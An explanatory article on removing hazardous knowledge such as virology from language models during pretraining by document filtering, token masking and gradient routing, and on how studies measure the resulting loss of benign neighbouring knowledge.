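# How much benign knowledge is lost when hazardous knowledge is masked or routed out of a language model

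## What are masking and routing, and what harmless knowledge can they take away?

Token masking and gradient routing are ways to train a language model so that it ends up without knowledge of a chosen subject, such as virology. Developers use both during pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model acquires most of its knowledge from a very large collection of text. With token masking, the model still receives text on the subject as input, but the developer doesn't train it to predict the words about that subject. With gradient routing, the developer directs what the model learns about the subject into a reserved group of its internal numbers and deletes that group at the end. An older and simpler method, document filtering, removes whole documents on the subject before training starts.

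The forget domain is the subject the developer wants the model not to know, and the retain domain is everything it should still know. Removing the forget domain usually causes some loss in the retain domain, called the collateral loss. This loss is likely to appear first in neighbouring knowledge, the part of the retain domain closest to the forget domain, such as general biology when virology is removed. Researchers have compared the methods mostly on models of 5 billion parameters or fewer, and mostly with harmless stand-ins for the dangerous subject. For example, Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medicine while keeping biology because they lacked the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities.

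### How a model learns a subject, and why the subject is hard to take out

A language model works on tokens. A token can be a word, but Raschka's *Next-token prediction* notes that it can also be part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space. In pretraining, the model reads the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The right answer is the token that actually comes next in the text, so nobody has to label anything. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes this process as a cycle of "guess, check, and update".

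The check is a number, the loss. Take a text of $N$ tokens, $w_1, \dots, w_N$, and a model with parameters $\theta$ (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Each token has an error $\ell_i$, and the loss is the average of these errors:

$$\ell_i = -\log p_\theta(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}), \qquad L(\theta) = \frac{\ell_1 + \dots + \ell_N}{N}.$$

A correct token adds about 0.69 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of 0.01. Forget loss and retain loss are this average over text from the forget domain and the retain domain, respectively. A higher loss means the model has less knowledge of that domain.

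The update uses the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. The training program then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta L(\theta),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. One step changes very little. Knowledge builds up over a great many of them, and nothing in the procedure keeps a place free for virology. A sentence about antibodies adjusts the same parameters as a recipe or a football report.

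A subject is hard to remove from a finished model because factual knowledge is spread across the parameters, so erasing some of it tends to disturb the rest (*Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, 2026). *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) uses the word "entanglement" when subjects share parameters, internal representations or processing pathways, and counts it among the causes of collateral damage when a developer removes knowledge from such a model.

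Attempts at such removal are called machine unlearning. One common technique, gradient ascent, reverses the training update on forget-domain text to raise the loss. The model then answers badly, but it may still hold the knowledge. *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning for language models, concludes that existing methods tend to hide knowledge rather than erase it. Hostile prompts or a little further training, even on harmless related text, can bring it back. Masking and routing are based on the idea that it is easier to control where knowledge goes, or whether it forms at all, than to remove it afterwards.

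### One paragraph under four methods

In a hypothetical paragraph from a virology article, half the text covers vaccine design and the other half gives a hazardous detail about the same virus.

> A vaccine can carry a copy of one protein from the virus's surface so that the body learns to recognise it. [Two sentences containing the hazardous detail.] Vaccinated volunteers then give blood, and the team measures the antibodies against that protein.

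In ordinary pretraining the model reads all four sentences, learns from all four, and stores the result wherever the updates happen to put it.

Under **document filtering**, a classifier (a small program that scores text) gives the whole article a single score. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, describe a two-stage version that first selects every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious ones, then uses a trained classifier to score those documents and drops the ones above a threshold. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, also used a classifier to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If the invented article scores above the threshold, the filter removes the vaccine sentences along with the hazardous ones; if it scores below, the filter keeps both.

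**Token masking** does split it. The classifier now scores each token separately, and the training program multiplies each token's error $\ell_i$ by a number $m_i$, which is 0 for a flagged token and 1 for any other:

$$L_{\text{mask}}(\theta) = m_1 \ell_1 + \dots + m_N \ell_N.$$

The model reads the paragraph from start to finish. Training ignores its predictions of the hazardous tokens and uses its predictions of the vaccine sentences as usual. When the model reaches the volunteers, the hazardous sentences are still in its context. This keeps the text coherent but makes the protection incomplete, because the last sentence produces an update, and part of that update can shape how the model represents the earlier hazardous words. Rathi and Radford raise this possibility.

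**Token removal** replaces each flagged token with a placeholder, so the model never sees the hazardous detail but has to learn from text with gaps. It might read a sentence about a vaccine, then a run of placeholders, then a sentence about volunteers, and it gets no training signal for the placeholders. Masking and removal are together called token filtering, and both depend on the quality of the labels. The word "virus" may belong to virology or to computer security, so Rathi and Radford built a classifier that uses the text on both sides of a token to label it.

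**Gradient routing** leaves the reading alone and changes where the learning goes. In the original form, from Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, the whole network makes the prediction, and masks then block or shrink the gradients on their way back through it. Suppose the developer reserves a small group of parameters, $\theta_{\text{forget}}$, for virology and calls the rest $\theta_{\text{retain}}$. On flagged text the update becomes

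$$\theta_{\text{forget}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{forget}} - \eta \nabla_{\theta_{\text{forget}}} L, \qquad \theta_{\text{retain}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{retain}}.$$

The model can use its general knowledge of proteins and grammar to predict the hazardous sentences, but training on them updates only the virology group. After training, the developer ablates this group by setting $\theta_{\text{forget}}$ to zero. The model contains the hazardous detail until then, whereas document filtering and token removal prevent it from learning that detail at all.

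Whether the vaccine sentences are removed depends on how much text each label covers. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) labels whole Wikipedia articles, which would put all four sentences in the virology group and remove them with it. Cloud and colleagues route selected tokens within children's stories, and labels that fine would let the vaccine sentences train the model normally. *Selective modularity*, a research agenda for this family of methods, treats the choice between labelling tokens, parts of sequences and whole sequences as an open design question.

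Ablation can also disrupt the remaining parameters, because they were trained to work with the deleted group. Shilov and colleagues prepare for this by switching the group off while the model trains on some of the retain-domain text, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it. Cloud and colleagues repair the damage afterwards with very brief further training on retain-domain text.

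| Method | What the model reads | What it learns from | What the developer deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | Nothing | Nothing | The whole article, before training |
| Token masking | All four sentences | The vaccine sentences | The training signal for the hazardous tokens |
| Token removal | The vaccine sentences and a run of placeholders | The vaccine sentences | The hazardous tokens, before the model reads them |
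| Gradient routing, labels on documents | All four sentences | All four, in the reserved parameters only | The reserved parameters, after training |
| Gradient routing, labels on tokens | All four sentences | The hazardous sentences in the reserved parameters, the vaccine sentences as usual | The reserved parameters, after training |

The document-filtering row assumes that the article scored above the threshold.

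### Four kinds of collateral loss

The most visible loss is harmless text removed along with hazardous text. O'Brien and colleagues print samples of what one of their filters removed, including an encyclopaedia article about a college basketball tournament cut short by the COVID-19 pandemic and a news report on steady oil prices during the spread of a new variant. They made the filters crude on purpose because they preferred removing too much to letting hazardous text through. Losing one basketball article probably matters little, since thousands of others teach a model the same things. The literature on vaccine trials is harder to spare because it is smaller, and its subject is close to that of the text the filter is looking for. Better classifiers and finer labels reduce this loss.

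Even with perfect labels, the model would learn nearby subjects less well. A model that has never learned how a virus gets into a cell has less to go on when it reads about cell membranes or the immune system. Shilov and colleagues, who removed biology, expected their models to do worse on medicine, chemistry and the environment for this reason. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), a study of suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining, starts from the observation that the text left after filtering still teaches some of the forget domain. To remove more of that domain, a developer has to filter out more of the surrounding text, which also removes more of the retain domain.

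Masking and routing also slow learning in general, largely regardless of subject, because separating subjects uses up some of a fixed amount of computation. A masked token takes as much computation to process as any other but provides no training signal of its own. Under routing, most of the network isn't updated on flagged text, and the developer finally discards parameters that took part in the training. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) give each hazardous subject its own small module. They sometimes switch on a random module during general text so that the shared parameters learn to work with or without it, but doing this too often causes interference and makes the whole model worse. A general slowdown should hurt history about as much as biology, which helps distinguish it from the loss of neighbouring knowledge, and a developer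 can in principle make up for it with a longer training run. Document filtering largely avoids it because the steps it saves can go to other text, though O'Brien and colleagues had to repeat a little of their data to fill the gap.

The loss that is easiest to overlook is that of harmless knowledge inside the forget domain. Most of virology is harmless, and much of it is useful. When Shilov and colleagues use every Wikipedia article classed as biology as their forget domain, nearly all of the knowledge they set out to remove is harmless. Yet studies in this field usually count high loss across the whole forget domain as a success. Roland and colleagues, for example, aim for low loss on the subjects a model should keep and high loss on each one it should not. By that standard, making a model unable to explain how a vaccine works counts as a success. The convention is reasonable for testing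 whether removal works at all, and nobody proposes to release a model without medical knowledge. But under this convention, a report of no collateral loss means only that the model lost no knowledge outside the forget domain.

### Why virology and cybersecurity are hard cases

Knowledge is dual-use when people can use it to help or to harm. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a post by the AI company Anthropic about the work of Roland and colleagues, gives two standard examples: virology can help a researcher create a vaccine or help someone design a deadly pathogen, and cybersecurity knowledge can help someone patch a flaw or exploit it. A defender who wants to confirm that a patch works has to understand how an attacker would have triggered the flaw, so the two do much the same work up to that point.

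Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, argues that benign and hazardous knowledge are hard to separate because of how the model represents them. Both kinds of work use the same technical vocabulary, so the early and middle layers build concepts that serve both, and the two kinds of task diverge mainly in the later layers. Networks also represent more features than they have neurons, so a change aimed at one concept can affect another. Ronchetti is writing about unlearning in finished models, and he says that his "boundary" between safe and unsafe requests reflects how he wrote the prompts, not a distance he measured. But shared vocabulary is also a problem before training, because a classifier can judge a word like "protein" or "overflow" only by the surrounding text, which in a virology or security paper may suit either purpose.

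Someone also has to decide where to draw the boundary around hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues warn that any such boundary tends to leave grey areas that people can exploit, and they avoid drawing one by using an existing set of test questions as their target. A narrow boundary around a few dangerous procedures spares vaccine design in principle, but it requires the classifier to make distinctions that experts might dispute, and the remaining text can still teach the model much of the knowledge behind those procedures. A broad boundary around all of virology makes labeling far easier, but it also puts vaccine design in the forget domain, where the usual scores don't count its removal as a loss.

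The stand-in subjects largely avoid this problem. Medicine and biology overlap, but a librarian could sort most texts into one or the other. Knowledge useful for defence and knowledge useful for attack belong to the same subject and often appear in the same paper. Roland and colleagues accept that clean separation may be impossible by any method when a dangerous capability overlaps heavily with a wanted one. Their design therefore makes the removal reversible, so that a vetted biosecurity laboratory could use a copy of the model with the virology module still in place.

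## How is collateral loss measured at equal removal?

A developer can always reduce collateral loss by removing less, so a figure for harmless knowledge lost is useful only beside a figure for how much forget-domain knowledge was removed. A fair test therefore uses matched removal, which means adjusting two methods to remove the same amount of forget-domain knowledge and then comparing how much other knowledge is lost under each. Deciding what counts as the same amount is hard because researchers use several measures of removal, and these don't always agree.

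### Forget loss against retain loss

Researchers usually plot one point per model, with retain loss on the horizontal axis and forget loss on the vertical. An unfiltered model is near the bottom left, since it predicts both kinds of text well. An untrained model is at the top right. Developers want a model at the top left, which predicts harmless text well and forget-domain text badly.

One method dominates another if, for every setting of the second, some setting of the first does at least as well on both axes and better on one. On the plot, the dominant method's curve runs above and to the left of the other along its whole length. If the curves cross, neither method dominates, and the better choice depends on how much removal the developer needs.

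Testing two methods at one setting each gives two points instead of two curves, which is often too little to rank the methods. The numbers below are invented.

| Model | Forget loss | Retain loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 2.80 | 2.40 |
| Method A, strong setting | 3.60 | 2.50 |
| Method B | 3.30 | 2.43 |
| Method A, weaker setting, first possibility | 3.30 | 2.42 |
| Method A, weaker setting, second possibility | 3.30 | 2.46 |

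At its strong setting, A removes more hazardous knowledge than B but also has a higher retain loss. Suppose the developer weakens A until its forget loss falls to 3.30, the same as B's. A's retain loss might then be 2.42, which would make A the better method at that level of removal, or 2.46, which would make B better. The original two points are compatible with either outcome.

Dividing collateral loss by removal corrects for unequal removal only if every further unit of removal adds the same collateral loss. A's strong setting has a collateral loss of 0.10 for 0.80 of removal, a ratio of 0.125, and B's ratio is 0.06, so B looks twice as efficient. Under the first possibility, however, A still has the lower collateral loss once removal is matched. Glarou and Jaggi report a ratio of this kind, the rise in loss on biology papers divided by the rise on medical papers. They use it mainly to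 compare variants of their own method that have about the same general loss, which makes the comparison much safer.

### Matching finished models, and matching checkpoints

The direct way to get a curve is to vary the method's setting, which for a filter is the classifier's threshold. Rathi and Radford varied this threshold for a token filter and a document filter so that each removed between 3% and 50% of all training tokens. They trained a new 521-million-parameter model at each threshold and plotted the models' loss on medical text against their loss on biology text. Readers can then compare the two filters' biology losses at the same medical loss.

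This supports the claim that matters to a developer, that one method loses less benign knowledge than another for the same removal, at least for that model size and those test texts. It takes a lot of compute because every point requires a full pretraining run. The horizontal comparison also has to be made at equal forget loss. Two filters that each remove 20% of the tokens may remove very different amounts of medical knowledge, since part of what a document filter removes is harmless sentences in medical articles.

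A variant that takes less compute compares finished models at a single point where their retain loss is equal. Glarou and Jaggi chose a token-filtering rate of 15% because, at their smallest model size, it gave about the same general loss as their own method. This comparison shows which method removes more at the same retain loss. If that method can be weakened gradually, it should also lose less benign knowledge at equal removal, but this has to be tested.

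Shilov and colleagues instead saved checkpoints, copies of the model at regular intervals during training, and drew each training run as a line on the plot. A run starts at the top right and moves down and to the left as the model learns. They compared the lines at equal retain loss because they were reasonably worried that a routed model might have a high forget loss only from being worse in general.

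Comparing models at equal retain loss can mean comparing a finished model with an unfinished one. Suppose A in the table is a routed model and B is a filtered one, and that B had a retain loss of 2.50 and a forget loss of 3.38 when 85% of its training was done. A has the same retain loss but a higher forget loss, 3.60, so it isn't simply an undertrained version of B. But no developer would release B at 85%, and the finished B has a retain loss 0.07 lower than A's. We still don't know which method loses less benign knowledge at equal removal, because either of the possibilities in the table could be true.

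The gap can be fairly large. To test relearning, Shilov and colleagues needed filtered models that matched their finished routed model on general knowledge, so they used checkpoints from step 8,500 of 9,689 for one filter and step 8,000 for a stricter one. The learning rate falls towards the end of a run, which usually lowers the loss, so a checkpoint at step 8,000 is probably worse than a model whose schedule was planned to finish there. It is hard to predict how this shifts the balance between forget loss and retain loss.

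Checkpoint matching suggests what longer training might achieve. If A keeps its lead in forget loss while extra training brings its retain loss down to 2.43, it will dominate the finished B, though it will have used more compute. Nobody has done this longer run, so the forecast is weaker evidence than a sweep of finished models.

Either comparison also depends on what the experimenters hold constant in training. In their Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained the filtered models for as many steps as the unfiltered one, so other text took the place of the deleted articles. A filtered model can then do better than the unfiltered model on general text, which makes its collateral loss there negative. In their experiment on children's stories, they trained the filtered models for one pass over the remaining text, so these models trained for fewer steps than the unfiltered one. Roland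 and colleagues adjusted the length of training so that their routed models, which have extra parameters, used the same total computation as the unfiltered model.

### From loss to compute

A difference of 0.07 in loss is hard to interpret. Loss falls quickly at the start of training and very slowly at the end, so the last few hundredths can take a large share of the run. Roland and colleagues therefore convert each loss into the amount of training that an unfiltered model, the baseline, needed to reach it. They evaluate the baseline about 100 times during its training and fit a learning curve $L$ to the results, with a separate curve for each test text:

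$$L(s) = A\,(s + s_0)^{-\alpha}, \qquad L^{-1}(\ell) = \left(\frac{A}{\ell}\right)^{1/\alpha} - s_0,$$

where $s$ is the number of training steps and $A$, $s_0$ and $\alpha$ are fitted numbers. The inverse $L^{-1}$ turns a loss back into a number of steps. The compute ratio is then

$$\mathrm{CR} = \frac{L^{-1}(\text{loss of the model})}{L^{-1}(\text{loss of the baseline})}.$$

For an invented curve with $A = 7.54$, $s_0 = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the baseline finishes at 10,000 steps with a loss of 3.00, and the formula for the ratio reduces to $(3.00/\ell)^{10}$.

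| Model's final loss | Steps the baseline needed for that loss | Compute ratio | Compute slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.0× |
| 3.03 | 9,053 | 0.91 | 1.1× |
| 3.10 | 7,204 | 0.72 | 1.4× |
| 3.30 | 3,855 | 0.39 | 2.6× |
| 6.00 | 10 | 0.001 | about 1,000× |

With $\alpha = 0.1$, a loss only 1% above the baseline's means that about a tenth of the training compute was wasted, and a loss 10% higher means that more than half was. These fractions are large because the exponent is small. For small changes, each 1% rise in loss corresponds to wasting about $1/\alpha$ percent of the compute, so the same rise represents more waste when the curve is flatter. With $\alpha = 0.05$ instead of 0.1, a final loss of 3.10 would give a ratio of 0.52 instead of 0.72. The same gap in loss can therefore be a small setback on one subject and a serious one on another, which makes raw losses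 on virology and general web text hard to compare.

The last column shows the compute slowdown, Rathi and Radford's measure, which is the compute spent on a filtered model divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. (The formula in their appendix inverts this fraction, but their headline figures use the version given here.) A developer wants a slowdown near 1 on harmless text. A larger slowdown on the forget domain means more removal. Shilov and colleagues report a compute penalty, which is 1 minus the compute ratio, so a ratio of 0.95 is a penalty of 5%.

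These measures aren't exact inverses across studies because the reference curves differ. Roland and colleagues follow one model through its training. Rathi and Radford use a series of fully trained models of increasing size and join their losses with straight lines on logarithmic axes. A ratio of 0.5 in Roland and colleagues' study therefore corresponds to a model of the same size stopped halfway through training, while a slowdown of 2 in Rathi and Radford's corresponds to a smaller model trained to the end with half the compute.

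The fitted curve is also a source of error. *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025), which studies curves of loss against compute, notes that the form of a fitted law depends on the range of compute and the set of learning curves used to fit it. Every compute ratio therefore depends on them too, most of all far from the measured points. The four models behind the curves of Shilov and colleagues range from 34 million to 254 million parameters, and the smallest used a little under 2% of the compute of the largest, so a penalty above about 98% lies outside the range they measured. The curve that Roland and colleagues fit has no lower limit on loss, although real text always remains partly unpredictable. They left the limit out so that a model better than the baseline would still get a ratio, but any ratio above 1 is an extrapolation. Their error bars cover the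 variation between three training runs but not the uncertainty in the baseline, and at 2 and 5 billion parameters they had only one run.

Converting loss into compute doesn't equalize removal either. On any one test text, a lower loss always gives a higher ratio, so a method that dominates on the loss plot also dominates after the conversion. If one model has ratios of 0.97 on harmless text and 0.60 on the forget domain, and another has 0.93 and 0.45, they still can't be ranked, as with A and B, because the first retains more of both kinds of knowledge.

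### When a high forget loss is misleading

A realistic target for the forget ratio is the value reached by a model trained on perfectly filtered data. The theoretical ideal is 0, but a model that has never seen a virology paper can still predict much of the grammar and ordinary vocabulary in one. A model with a much higher forget loss than the filtered model may be suppressing knowledge it still contains, or its predictions may have broken down.

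Ablation can cause the second problem. If the deleted parameters raised the score of the word "antibody", the remaining network may give that word a probability of one in a billion. One such token adds 20.7 to the sum of errors, whereas a uniform guess over a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would add 10.8. A few of these tokens can greatly raise the average, but that increase is not evidence that the model lost more facts.

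Shilov and colleagues correct for this with calibration. After training, they add one adjustable number per vocabulary token to the model's raw scores, and they train only those numbers, to minimise

$$\ell_{\text{forget}} + 100\,\ell_{\text{retain}}.$$

Each number is the same in every sentence, so it can restore how common a word is in general but can hardly restore a fact. The weight of 100 stops the repair from worsening predictions on harmless text. The researchers calibrate the filtered models in the same way to keep the comparison fair. They also check how the errors are spread over individual tokens, since an average can hide a few extreme ones. Calibrated losses should not be plotted on the same axis as raw ones, and the researchers turn calibration off when they compare leakage across model sizes.

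Relearning tests check whether knowledge was removed or only suppressed. The experimenter trains the finished model further on forget-domain text and measures how fast the loss falls, since suppressed knowledge should come back quickly. Results from Glarou and Jaggi show why forget loss alone is not enough. Their method adds occasional gradient-ascent steps on medical text to pretraining on filtered data, and they tried two ways of keeping the running statistics that set the size and direction of each update. In a model of 113 million parameters, one version raised medical loss by 0.47 over the unfiltered model and the other by 10.99. Judged by forget loss, the second appeared to remove far more, but both needed about the same amount of further training to recover, respectively 1.66 and 1.62 times as much as a model with filtering alone.

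There are two common designs. Roland and colleagues give every model the same small sample, 512 sequences or about half a million tokens, and convert the best loss it reaches into a compute ratio. This sample is a smaller fraction of the original training for larger models, which explains part of any apparent gain in robustness with size. Rathi and Radford, Shilov and colleagues, and Glarou and Jaggi instead measure how much text a model needs to return to the unfiltered model's loss.

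That count depends on how good the attack is, so the experimenter has to search for the learning rate that works fastest against each model. The count can also be coarse. At Glarou and Jaggi's largest model size, the filtered model recovered after about 100,000 tokens, which is only two or three training steps of 40,960 tokens each. This is the denominator of their main ratio, so one step more or less would change the ratio a good deal, although they average over three fine-tuning runs. A generally weak model may also relearn slowly for reasons unrelated to removal, so Shilov and colleagues repeated their test on the undertrained filtered checkpoints.

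A model can recover on one measure without recovering on another. Glarou and Jaggi stopped training each model when its loss on medical papers matched the unfiltered model's, then tested it on medical questions. At 521 million parameters, the average error on the correct answers was still 1.54 higher than the unfiltered model's after document filtering and 2.34 higher after token filtering. A plausible explanation is that the models had learned the style and vocabulary of medical papers faster than the facts. Two methods matched on one measure of removal can therefore differ considerably on another, so claims of matched removal need to include the measure used.

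### Questions instead of running text

Loss on running text is a weaker measure of removal when one of the methods is token masking, because masking acts directly on the errors that forget loss adds up. Rathi and Radford call the measure "somewhat 'privileged'" for this reason. A masked model may hold more information about the medical words in its training text than its predictions show, so matching it to a document-filtered model on forget loss could overstate how much masking removed.

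Exam questions are a more independent check, but small models can hardly answer them, and guessing alone gives 25% on questions with four options. Rathi and Radford found that even their smaller unfiltered models were too weak on such questions to show whether filtering had done anything, so they report these scores only for models of 1.8 billion parameters. This affects measurements of collateral loss as much as measurements of removal. If an unfiltered model scores 27% on biology, no method can lower its score much, so a finding of "no measurable loss" is close to guaranteed. Small tests make losses even harder to detect. The biology part of MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, has 454 items in the version Glarou and Jaggi use. For a model that gets 30% right, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way, so a real fall of 3 points could easily go unnoticed.

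Glarou and Jaggi use task loss instead. They give the model a question without the options and measure the average error per token on the text of the correct answer. If a model's probability for a one-token answer drops from 0.02 to 0.01, its accuracy may not change, but its task loss rises by 0.69. They average over four checkpoints from the last tenth of training to reduce noise. Task loss can detect small changes in weak models, and most models in this field are weak. But it also depends on things other than knowledge, such as how likely the model is to use the answer's exact wording, and a lower task loss doesn't guarantee that the model gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones.

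### Which neighbouring text to test

The measured collateral loss depends heavily on what the experimenter tests. The three studies that test neighbouring knowledge most directly use different texts.

| Study | Forget domain | Neighbouring knowledge | More distant knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | Medical papers from PubMed | Biology papers from bioRxiv; MMLU biology | Papers from arXiv and PhilPapers; other MMLU subjects |
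| Glarou and Jaggi | Medical papers from PubMed; medical questions | 18 of the 26 subjects on bioRxiv; MMLU biology | General web text; abstracts from arXiv; papers from PhilPapers; other MMLU subjects |
| Shilov and colleagues | Wikipedia articles on biology | Wikipedia articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment | Wikipedia articles on culture, geography, history and society |

Much of bioRxiv, a site where biologists post papers before review, is close to medicine, and both groups that remove medical knowledge count virology, immunology and neurology as medical. Rathi and Radford use a language model to take medical documents out of their biology test, and then remove the remaining medical tokens. Glarou and Jaggi sort papers by subject and set aside eight subjects, including immunology, microbiology and neuroscience, as too close to medicine. Both choices are reasonable,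 because a model without medical knowledge should do badly on an immunology paper. But the more of this closely related biology an experimenter excludes from the test, the smaller the collateral loss will look.

In the Wikipedia experiment the roles are reversed, with biology as the forget domain and medicine as a neighbour. Shilov and colleagues give each article a single topic, so an article on antibiotics filed under medicine can contain a lot of biology. When a model gets worse at that article, the total change combines intended removal and collateral loss without separating them. They also average over the three neighbouring topics, which could hide a large loss in medicine if the loss in earth science is small.

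The choice of text used to measure retain loss can reverse the ranking of two methods. Shilov and colleagues compared a filter that deletes only biology with a stricter one that also deletes the three neighbouring topics. The stricter filter gives the better trade-off when retain loss is measured on general knowledge, but the worse one when it is measured on neighbouring knowledge.

A broad test set can hide damage to a single subject. Roland and colleagues' main score for harmless knowledge combines educational web pages, scientific papers and computer code. If biology made up 2% of such a mixture and its loss rose by 0.30, the average would rise by only 0.006. Narrower tests avoid this dilution, but their labels often come from the classifier that chose the training data. Glarou and Jaggi point out that their web-text tests may miss what the classifier misses, which is partly why they also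 test on papers and exam questions from outside the web-text collection.

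## What does deleting whole documents cost?

Document filtering is the baseline that masking and routing need to improve on. Several large developers say they filter hazardous text out of their pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that none explains precisely what it removed, how much, or with what effect. Most of the public evidence comes from two studies published in August 2025. Both found almost no loss on their tests of benign knowledge, though neither used a test that could easily detect a loss of specialist biology knowledge.

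### Why a thorough filter deletes so much harmless text

Running a filter takes little computation. O'Brien and colleagues' filter used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. The larger drawback is that the filter also deletes harmless text.

The first stage of their filter flags any document that contains two or more terms from a list. To build the list, the researchers started with papers that the makers of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction, had labelled as relevant to its biology questions. A language model extracted technical terms from about 15,000 of these papers, and the researchers kept a term only if at least 40% of its appearances in their collection of biology papers were in papers with that label. The final 6,178 terms include "filoviruses", the family that contains Ebola, but also "bioinformatics", "memory B cells"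 and "Taq DNA polymerase", an enzyme that laboratories commonly use to copy DNA.

Recall is the share of hazardous documents that a filter flags, and precision is the share of flagged documents that really are hazardous. If a collection holds $H$ hazardous documents, a filter with recall $r$ and precision $p$ deletes $rH$ of them, along with this many harmless ones:

$$rH \cdot \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

On one labelled test set, the word list had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%. For every 100 hazardous documents, it therefore deletes 98, along with $98 \times 0.56 / 0.44 \approx 125$ harmless ones.

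The ratio is probably worse on the open web, because hazardous documents are much rarer in ordinary training data than in the test set, where they made up about 36%. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure how accurate their filters were on the training data, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. The word list flagged 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training, or about 35 million out of 410 million. When they deleted only the flagged documents that a classifier scored above 0.5, the share deleted fell to 0.94%. If the classifier was roughly accurate, the word list alone deleted around eight harmless documents for each hazardous one.

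A classifier reduces this waste but can't eliminate it, because some hazardous documents get low scores. To catch them, a developer has to lower the threshold into a range where most documents are harmless. In the final stage of training, a threshold of 0.5 deleted 2.02% of the documents, while the threshold of 0.0105 that the researchers chose for their main experiments deleted 4.96%. The additional documents all scored between those two thresholds, so if the scores were accurate probabilities, most of these documents were harmless. The classifier also reads long documents in pieces, and the whole document is deleted if any piece scores above the threshold.

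### What the 6.9-billion-parameter models lost

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., ICLR 2026) is the largest of the open experiments. O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The first stage used 500 billion tokens of web text, and the second used 50 billion tokens with a higher share of scientific papers and instruction data. They filtered the data in each stage with either the word list alone or the word list followed by the classifier.

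They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP's biology questions in two formats. In the first, the prompt lists four options and the model picks one. In the second, each option is scored separately, and the model's answer is the one to which it gives the highest probability, adjusted for length. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing scores 25% on everything except the general average.

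| Filter in the main stage | Filter in the final stage | WMDP, options shown | WMDP, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Word list | Word list | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Word list | Word list and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Word list and classifier | Word list and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |
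| Word list and classifier | Word list | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 56.2 |

MMLU scores fell by 1.7 points with what the researchers call their strong filter (second row) and by 0.1 with their weak one (third row). In a blog post about the work, O'Brien and colleagues write that they were surprised by how little harm came from deleting roughly a tenth of the data. They came to see deleting too little as a more common problem than deleting too much.

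Differences of a point or two are hard to interpret because there is only one model per setting. The strong filter deleted nearly twice as many final-stage documents as the weak one, yet its model scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions when the answer options were shown. The weak filter's model gained 1.8 points on the general average, but almost all of this came from a 7-point rise on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. Removing text about pathogens probably didn't cause that rise directly.

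With the weak filter, the researchers also replaced the documents deleted in the final stage with others that contained listed terms but that the classifier had approved, to keep the share of scientific text about the same. This is sensible practice for a developer, but it means the model was trained on other scientific text in place of what was deleted, so the MMLU score probably understates the loss from deletion alone.

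### Could multiple-choice questions reveal a loss of specialist biology?

The tests by O'Brien and colleagues would probably not reveal a loss of benign biology knowledge unless it was large. They split MMLU into 53 subjects outside biology and a biology group made up of the high-school and college questions. They left virology and medical genetics out of both groups because they overlap with WMDP, so two of the subjects most likely to be affected have no separate score. They show the biology group's results only as bars on a chart, without the numbers. They describe the effects on general ability as minor, but their explicit claim of "no apparent net degradation" covers only abilities outside biology.

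A published biology score would still be imprecise, because MMLU has so few biology questions. High-school and college biology make up about 3% of the test, so a 10-point fall in both would lower the overall score by only 0.3 points. Biology therefore can't explain all of the 1.7-point fall under the strong filter. The four biological subjects are about 5% of the questions, so their scores would have had to fall by some 33 points, which would put a model that began near 50% well below the 25% expected from guessing. Either scores in other subjects fell too, or part of the fall is chance variation between training runs.

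The questions are also too basic, because a model could lose much of the specialist literature and still answer college questions about cells and inheritance. The papers that the weak filter deleted include one on small RNA molecules in the blood of hepatitis B patients and one on whether infections contribute to Crohn's disease.

Test-taking shortcuts can also hide a loss of knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original WMDP biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues found 405 questions that three other models all answered correctly from the answer choices alone, and removed them from their main multiple-choice test. Even the model with the strong filter scored 49% on those 405. They used the standard version of MMLU, so if it contains similar shortcuts, a model that had lost some biology knowledge would keep part of its score.

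On WMDP, the strong filter removed 42% of the model's lead over guessing on hazardous questions when the answer options were visible, and all of it when they were hidden. Results for harmless biology might also differ between the two formats, in which case a stable multiple-choice score would hide a loss of recall. Prediction error on research papers, sorted by subject, would be a more sensitive test, and other researchers could run it because the models are public. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists as an open question whether filtering one domain has substantial unintended effects on another.

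### One filter at many thresholds

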